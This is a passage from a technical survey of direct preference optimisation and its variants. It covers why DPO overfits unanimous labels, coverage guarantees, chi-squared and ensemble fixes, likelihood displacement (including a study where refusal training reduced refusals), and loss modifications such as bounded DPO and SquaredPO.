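| Labels on the pair | All favour the first answer | All favour the second answer | Unanimous either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 1% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 33% |
| 10 | 11% | almost 0 | 11% |

When each pair has only one label, that label marks the less popular answer as preferred one time in five, and the loss then pushes the popular answer's probability towards zero. Pooling similar pairs would help, but a network with billions of parameters can also fit each pair separately.

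A larger $\beta$ still slows the process. To reduce the loss on a pair to 0.01, the implicit reward gap has to reach 4.6. At $\beta=0.1$ this requires the odds to change by a factor of about $10^{20}$, but at $\beta=5$ a factor of 2.5 is enough. Once the gap reaches 4.6, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 1%, so further movement is slow. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) says that $\beta$ can limit the speed of training but cannot change where it ends.

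RLHF may be more robust because its explicit reward model usually underfits unanimous labels, and so learns a finite reward gap between the two answers. Azar and colleagues attribute this underfitting partly to developers regularising the reward model. If the gap is 3 and the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal odds are about 20 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{13}$ to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. Underfitting therefore restores the influence of $\beta$, but does not keep the policy close to the starting model when $\beta$ is small. The explanation is plausible, although the paper's experiments include no explicit reward models.

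### IPO and its finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) removes the infinite gap by changing what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the data, $P$ is the preference rate and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for DPO and RLHF. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference rate from 99% to 99.3% therefore counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

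IPO uses the preference rate itself, $\Psi(P)=P$, which cannot exceed 1. The policy then maximises its average win rate against the answers in the data, which is the Borda count. The loss that follows from this choice is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

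Each label sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the difference of log-ratios, so the target for the implicit reward gap is one half. Going past the target increases the loss. When labels conflict, the average of their targets minimises the loss. For two answers, this makes the best implicit reward gap the share of labels for the first answer minus one half. The next table compares the methods for a reference model that gives both answers the same probability.

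| Share of labels for the first answer | DPO reward gap | IPO reward gap | Probability at beta 1, DPO and IPO | Probability at beta 0.1, DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 55% and 51% | 88% and 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 80% and 57% | 99.9999% and 95% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 99% and 62% | practically 100% and 99.3% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 100% and 62% | 100% and 99.3% |

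IPO gives nearly the same result whether the observed share is 99% or 100%, and a developer can always choose a $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to the reference model. But IPO's finite target does not correct wrong labels. If the only label on a pair is a mistake, IPO at $\beta=0.1$ still gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.3%. Label smoothing also sets a finite target, but the developer must assume an error rate.

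Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three answers, A, B and C, using one adjustable number per answer and no language model. In the first dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose A at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when $\beta$ was large. They also report that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins to zero at every $\beta$. The dataset printed for that run is probably a misprint, because it contains only two contradictory labels on A and B, which cannot affect C. The conclusion still holds for any answer that loses all its comparisons. Most rejected answers in real datasets do, because they appear only once.

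These small experiments confirm the algebra, and there is also some evidence from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same $\beta$.

### Answers outside the data

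Azar and colleagues show that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data include every answer the reference model can give. Otherwise its loss, like DPO's, fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the compared answers.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers. The dataset has two contradictory labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other the reverse, and no comparisons involving answer 3. If the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest when they stay equal. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, and so does any policy that approaches (0, 0, 1) while keeping the first two equal.

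Suppose the preference data compares only answers 1 and 2. The reference model gives each of them a probability of almost 50%, and gives answer 3 a probability of one in a million. One policy stays close to the reference model, while a second moves almost all its probability to answer 3 but keeps answers 1 and 2 equally likely. The average DPO loss is 0.693 for both policies because it depends only on how the probability of answer 1 relative to answer 2 has changed. The KL divergence from the reference model, however, is almost zero for the first policy and 13.8 for the second. Two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model and then optimises the policy against it, would therefore give the second policy a penalty of $13.8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL term. The DPO loss gives it no penalty for this shift.

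In the general case, each comparison is a row of a matrix $Q$, with $+1$ for the chosen answer, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 for every other answer. Let $v$ be the list of log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for all answers. The loss depends on $v$ only through the product $Qv$, so it doesn't change when we add to $v$ any vector $u$ in the null space of $Q$, meaning any $u$ with $Qu=0$. In the example, the rows are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, so the null space contains $u=(-1,-1,0)$. Adding it to $v$ divides the first two probabilities by $e$, about 2.7, and answer 3 can take up the freed probability.

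Rafailov and colleagues use contradictory labels to ensure that the null space contains such a vector. But every row has one $+1$ and one $-1$, so lowering the probabilities of all the compared answers to a prompt by the same factor never changes the loss, whether or not the labels conflict. Contradictory labels are useful in the example because they give the loss a minimum at a finite reward gap.

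When the labels are also one-sided, even more outcomes are possible. Fisch and colleagues studied datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. They proved that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and each chosen answer keeps some positive probability, however small. If the two answers in a pair start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, a policy that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one $6\times10^{-25}$ has a loss of 0.004. A policy that gives them $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-30}$ has the same loss, although it almost always writes something that no annotator has judged.

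These proofs show what the loss permits, but the result of training also depends on the starting point, the network and the optimiser. If each answer has its own parameter, the gradients from the two contradictory labels cancel from the start and the policy stays at the reference model. In a language model, answers share parameters, so changing one answer's probability changes others.

Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent neural network to test the effect of shared parameters. The network makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so it can produce 27 sequences. They first trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss) to a single preference between two of them. At $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually to just a few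 of them. Repeated DPO runs differed widely, as one would expect when many policies fit equally well, and some left much of the probability on the chosen sequence. A single preference is an extreme case, and the experiment included no RLHF run for comparison.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the problem in terms of coverage. They assume that the answers in the data come from the reference model, and they call coverage global if there is a constant $C$ such that

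$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt and answer. They proved that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers. With one answer at one in a million, $C$ is already a million. For texts of several hundred words, it is so large that the guarantee is useless.

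Without global coverage, even a nearly perfect implicit reward does not guarantee that the trained model stays close to the reference model. Suppose that answers 1 and 2 are equally good, so the reference model is already optimal, and that the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both. At $\beta=0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$ and moves 9.5% of the probability to answer 3. If the reference model gave answer 3 zero probability, the KL divergence would be infinite. Song and colleagues proved that both DPO and IPO can produce an infinite divergence in this way. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite. It is about 1.0 if the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of one in a million.

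RLHF has a limit on the KL divergence if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The optimal policy's KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in average reward over the reference model, and this gain is at most $2R$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

RLHF therefore needs the reference model to cover only the policies within this distance, which is called local coverage. Song and colleagues note that even local coverage can be poor, because a modest KL divergence allows a rare answer to become hugely more likely. In the example with a divergence of 1.0, answer 3 is 95,000 times as likely as under the reference model.

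Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds an actual KL penalty to the DPO loss. At each step, the policy generates some answers, and the penalty depends on how much more likely those answers are under the policy than under the reference model. When the policy in the example gives answer 3 a probability of 9.5%, about one sample in ten is answer 3, with a log-ratio of 11.5. This drift doesn't show up in the preference pairs, because they never contain that answer. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the samples, but generating them takes time.

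Song and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using three random seeds per setting.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. These gains are useful, and the lower divergence is direct evidence that the penalty works. But HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the summaries, and its penalty cannot show whether an unfamiliar answer is good or bad.

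### Chi-squared penalties

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty even when it works as intended. It averages the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's answers, so it rises slowly as a rare answer becomes more likely. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages $z$ itself. In the example where the KL divergence is 1.0, the average of $z$ is about 9,000.

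The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), needs only a small change to the DPO loss. It replaces each $\log z$ with

$$z+\log z,$$

and clips very large gaps. The added $z$ makes large increases in probability expensive. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores answer 3 higher than the others by 1 and $\beta=0.1$. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy raises answer 3 from one in a million to about 2%. Under the χPO penalty, it raises it to about nine in a million.

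Huang and colleagues describe this as pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means treating poorly supported options as worse than they look. It leads to a single-policy guarantee, meaning that the trained policy does about as well as any policy whose usual answers the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if nobody would want that policy.

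An example with four answers and $n$ labelled pairs illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO. For $n=100$, the reference model gives a safe answer 50% of the time, two rare answers 0.5% each and a worthless answer 49%. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner is uncertain only about which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the 100 pairs, so that the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrongly, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ gives the bad rare answer a probability of 60% and has an average reward of 0.20, lower than the reference model's 0.26. χPO gives that answer a probability of 3% and has an average reward of 0.47. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases DPO's average reward to 0.42, so careful tuning removes much of the difference here. With more data, though, DPO improves far more slowly than χPO, even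 at the best $\beta$ for each.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task. One epoch is one pass through the data.

| Beta | Epochs | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

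At the usual setting of one epoch and $\beta=0.05$, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's main advantage is that it tolerates poor settings, though it too got worse after four epochs at the larger $\beta$. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the method to noisy labels and to labels altered to protect annotators' privacy.

Huang and colleagues proved that if preferences can be cyclic, no algorithm can always find a Nash policy from offline data that cover only that policy well. The algorithm also needs information about how the policy fares against answers outside the data.

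### Imitation losses and distillation

Another fix adds an imitation loss, which is lower when the policy gives high probability to answers from a baseline, usually the chosen answers. In the contradictory-label example, the average imitation loss on answers 1 and 2 is 0.69 if each has a probability of one half and 13.8 if each has a probability of one in a million. The policy can therefore no longer move to answer 3 without increasing the loss.

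*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives this loss from a game between the policy and a reward model. The reward model is chosen to fit the preference data while also giving the policy's answers low scores compared with the baseline's. A policy that depends on answers with uncertain rewards will therefore do poorly. The single-policy guarantee for this approach assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that if a network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of their probabilities. Language models do not have this property, and Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail without it. The added loss may still be useful in practice.

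Fisch and colleagues instead train an explicit reward model $r$ and distil it into the policy. For any two answers, training minimises the squared difference between the explicit and implicit reward gaps:

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The targets are finite because the reward model's scores are finite. Apart from the scale of the target, IPO is the special case in which every chosen answer scores 1 and every rejected answer scores 0. Distillation can also use unlabelled pairs, so a developer can add new answers to the data, but the reward model must score them first.

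The policy inherits the reward model's errors, so the team also proposed pessimistic versions. One version trains several reward models and aims for a policy that improves on the reference model even according to the least favourable of them. The team tested the methods on summaries in which longer answers won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. They used five reward models trained on samples with different length biases. The new methods did significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data and about as well on unbiased data.

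### Unknown data sources

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the answers in the data came from the reference model, but often they did not. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption by training several models instead of one.

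The PEPO method splits the preference pairs into parts and trains a small DPO-like add-on to the language model on each part. It then gives every answer the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives it, after correcting for differences in scale, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another gives them 50%, 49% and 1%. Ignoring the correction, PEPO gives answer 3 a probability of 1.2%. An answer that became likely by chance in one training run will therefore probably get a low probability from PEPO.

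No one can compute these minimum probabilities for all possible texts. PEPO can instead draw an answer from one model and accept it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the answer is under the other models. This becomes slow when the models disagree, so the larger experiments use an approximation that combines the models token by token.

On AlpacaEval 2, the approximate version beat the initial 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an imitation loss. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch. The models were trained on UltraFeedback, where the assumptions behind the other two methods fail.

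The theory only loosely supports these results. It treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table, and the number of preference pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of possible answers. With one prompt and ten answers, the theorem would require 27 models for a 95% guarantee, but the experiments used two or three because larger ensembles left too little data for each model. PEPO also produces an ensemble whose models must run together, which makes it unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training.

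| Repair | Main assumptions behind the guarantee | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | The data include every answer the reference model can give | A unique optimum, with a distance from the reference model that beta controls |
| HyPO | Bounded rewards, a suitable KL limit and local coverage | A policy close to the best one under the two-stage objective |
| χPO | Bradley-Terry preferences, answers from the reference model, a network that can represent the optimum | A policy about as good as any that the data cover well |
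| Imitation loss | A baseline that the data cover well, a convex set of policies | The same as χPO, with a weaker bound |
| Distillation | An accurate reward model, pairs that cover all answers | The RLHF optimum for that reward model |
| PEPO | Bradley-Terry preferences, a finite table of answers, enough models | The same as χPO, without knowing where the answers came from |

### Early stopping

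A developer could stop training before the policy has moved far. The reward gap becomes infinite only in the limit, and a short run never gets near that limit. The χPO experiment supports stopping early, since DPO did about as well as χPO after one epoch at the usual $\beta$.

It is hard to know when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the one that wrote the best answers. The validation pairs, like the training pairs, give no information about answers outside the data. The best stopping point can also differ between pairs. Fisch and colleagues argue from a simplified model of text that training damages pairs of similar answers first, so stopping early enough to protect them may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers differ clearly. Instead of relying on the loss, developers can generate answers at several checkpoints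 and have people or a separate model judge them.

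## Why does the probability of preferred answers fall during training?

DPO is meant to make chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. In practice, both often become less likely, and the loss still improves because the probability of the rejected answers falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the chosen answers' probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other texts, and the harm depends on which ones gain it.

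### The loss depends only on the gap

Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 10% to both the chosen and the rejected answer to a prompt. After some training, the chosen answer has a probability of 5% and the rejected one 0.5%. The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585. The total probability of all other texts has risen from 80% to 94.5%. A policy that assigned 18% and 1.8% to the two answers would have the same loss and would leave the total for the other texts at about 80%.

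The loss fixes only the ratios between compared answers, so the probability of the chosen answer can fall during training but does not have to. Suppose a model had a separate adjustable score for each answer and converted the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A training step on one pair would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount. The log-probability of the chosen answer would then change in proportion to $1-\pi(y_c)+\pi(y_r)$, which is always positive, so training on a single pair could never make the chosen answer less likely. The fall occurs in real networks because the answers share parameters.

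### How one update moves both answers

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out the effect of a small training step. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a DPO step moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2.$$

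The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is positive, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. The chosen answer becomes less likely overall when this decrease exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$, the increase from its own gradient. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so the product is 1.2. The log-probability of the chosen answer then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the rejected answer by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the gap between them grows by 2.6 even though both fall.

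A single pair can lower the probability of its own chosen answer only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product cannot exceed $\|g_c\|^2$, however similar the answers are. The rejected answer's gradient can be longer when that answer has more tokens. Updates from other pairs can also lower the chosen answer's probability.

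In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed these products for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the test pairs of UltraFeedback and found that 71.4% were positive. They attribute this to developers building preference datasets from several models' answers to the same prompt, which are often nearly identical. In one UltraFeedback pair, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

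The similarity between answers also affects where the lost probability goes. A language model scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector matches a hidden representation of the text so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". These answers start with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and in the training pair "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one.

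Since −1 is greater than −2, shifting the model's hidden representation in the positive direction favours "No" over "Never", but it favours "Yes" even more. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by 2.7, in line with the preference label, but it also lowers the probability of "No" from 60% to 41% and raises that of "Yes" from 10% to 51%.

Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, for one-token answers, the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the chosen and rejected tokens are near-synonyms, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and the remaining vector may point to an unrelated or opposite word.

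The test used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each model was first trained to give the chosen word, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
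| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

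The probability of the preferred answer can fall even when a model trains on one prompt with one-word answers. The fall therefore doesn't require limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, or long answers, which earlier researchers had blamed. Razin and colleagues found similar falls with IPO, and in models that had not first learned to give the preferred word.

### The CHES score

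For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs will cause a fall. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden representations that the model computes just before each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

The formula has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with hidden representations in place of gradients. If the preferred answer has $H_c=(3,1)$, a rejected answer with $H_r=(4,2)$ scores $14-10=4$, while one with $H_r=(1,3)$ scores $6-10=-4$. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Computing the score takes a single pass over the data and no training. The derivation treats the hidden representations as freely adjustable and replaces a set of coefficients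 with 1, so the formula needed an experimental check.

The team scored preference pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model on subsets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. High-scoring pairs produced large falls, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers more likely.

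*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) reported the fall earlier and suggested that it comes from pairs of answers that differ in only a few words. In this experiment, neither the number of differing words nor a comparison of only the two answers' last hidden representations predicted the falls.

The score's success is partly due to answer length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the products between hidden representations were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer chosen one. Removing pairs with high raw scores would therefore teach the model to write longer answers. To avoid this, the team filtered the data with a version of the score that corrects for length.

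### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Most worryingly, training a model with DPO to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. A judge model marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both answers refused or both complied. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts.

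In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", making one refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely, and harmful answers became more likely. Other pairs contained two harmful answers, and training treated one of them as preferred. Training on either kind of pair alone also reduced refusals.

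The team compared three remedies. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Replacing the models' own answers with human-labelled ones from the benchmark worked too, and the chosen answers then became more likely.

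This is strong evidence that the fall can matter, since the training was meant only to teach refusal. It is weaker evidence for the CHES score as a tool, because pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have high scores. A developer might therefore get much of the same benefit by keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. The score should be more useful where no judge can sort answers into two clear kinds.

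### Squeezing towards likely words

Ren and Sutherland found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) that lowering an answer's probability also squeezes probability towards tokens that the model already favoured, according to *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026).

The effect follows from the way scores are converted to probabilities. A step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14.9% and 0.1%, and the last is the rejected one. A step of size 1 changes them to about 69%, 20%, 11% and 0.02%. The most likely token gains about nine percentage points, nearly all of them from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token had so little probability to lose.

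When both answers are single words, pushing up the chosen word cancels the changes that pushing down the rejected word makes to other words' scores. But longer answers soon diverge, and training then pushes down the rejected answer's later tokens in contexts where it doesn't push up any chosen token. Datasets written by other models often contain rejected answers that the model being trained is unlikely to produce.

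*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to unseen answers. The paper's argument starts from the slope of the loss. When the chosen answer has a probability of 5% and the rejected one 0.5%, lowering the rejected answer by 0.01 percentage points changes the loss ten times as much as raising the chosen one by the same amount. But training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and DPO weights the two log-probabilities equally. The imbalance therefore cannot explain why the chosen answer's probability falls without the paper's further point that the two answers share many tokens and patterns.

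In a toy experiment, a small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. The probability of the preferred answers first rose and then fell, while two answers outside the training data became more likely. The network trained for 500 passes over the data, far more than is normal for a language model.

The team also trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When the 13-billion-parameter model wrote both answers in each pair, the share of its solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. When neither answer came from the model, the share fell to 26.8%. The log-probability of rejected answers fell most slowly when the model had written both answers, which fits the explanation. The source of the answers mattered much less for the larger model, whose share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% when neither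 answer was its own.

### When a fall is harmless

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues reply in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) that some fall is expected if developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, as many do. Suppose this fine-tuning succeeds perfectly, so that the reference model writes answers with the same frequencies as the chosen ones in the data. The average change in the log-probability of chosen answers is then

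$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

If the chosen answers follow the reference model's distribution, the average change in their log-probability is the forward KL divergence with a minus sign. This divergence averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's. Since a KL divergence is never negative, any change from the reference model's distribution lowers the average log-probability, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose the chosen answers are excellent 50% of the time, acceptable 40% and poor 10%, and the reference model matches this. If training changes the model's frequencies to 80%, 19% and 1%, its output has clearly improved, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers has fallen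 by 0.29.

The argument explains why a fall doesn't prove failure, but it doesn't determine how large the fall should be or which answers should gain probability. A model that moved from "No" to "Yes" would also satisfy the equation. The argument also depends on the fine-tuning, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls without it.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The size of the fall is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of the same word gained. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by only 21 percentage points, but some of that went to "yes". Developers can tell benign from catastrophic displacement only by reading what the model writes.

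Razin and colleagues accept that the fall may often be harmless in general chatbot training, where DPO has worked well. Yang and colleagues' experiments with DPO-Shift support this view, because keeping the probability of chosen answers higher did not by itself make the models better. Perplexity on chosen answers was 19.0 after DPO, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 5%, and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with a setting of 0.95, which corresponds to 22%. On MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4o scored out of 10, DPO-Shift with the same setting did slightly worse than DPO on Llama-3-8B (6.44 against 6.51) and equally well on Qwen2-7B.

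### Changing the loss

Several methods modify the loss to penalise a drop in the chosen answer's probability more heavily. The next table applies them to the opening example, in which that probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 0.5%, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Loss | Before | After | Does the change still improve the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | Yes |
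| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 0.753 | No |
| DPO with an imitation loss of weight 1 | 3.00 | 3.58 | No |
| Bounded DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.696 | No |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.598 | Yes |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.003 | Yes |

DPO-Positive comes from Pal and colleagues. It subtracts a penalty from the implicit reward gap whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

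$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c-\hat r_r-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_c)\big).$$

In the example, any $\lambda$ above 3.3 makes the change unattractive. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that lowering the rejected answer's probability far enough can still outweigh the penalty. With $\lambda=5$ and the chosen answer's probability at 5%, this happens once the rejected answer's probability drops below about 0.16%. They also object to the imitation loss. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's upward push on the chosen answer has a weight of at most 0.1, so an imitation loss of weight 1 dominates training and can pull the model far from the reference.

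Their alternative, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. With an equal mixture, this value never falls below half the rejected answer's starting probability, so suppressing that answer further gains nothing. They proved that, for a single pair, the chosen answer then keeps at least half its starting probability if every training step lowers the loss.

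On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.3% with DPO, 26.5% with DPO-Positive, 26.0% with the imitation loss and 27.2% with bounded DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.7%, 72.5%, 73.5% and 74.3%, in the same order. Bounded DPO scored highest at both sizes, but each score comes from a single run and the test has only 541 prompts, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

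In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that any replacement for DPO's KL penalty must meet to prevent the probabilities of both answers from vanishing. They propose SquaredPO, which meets this condition and replaces DPO's $\beta\log t$ with $\beta(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. They describe this as DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each answer, doubling when the answer's probability halves.

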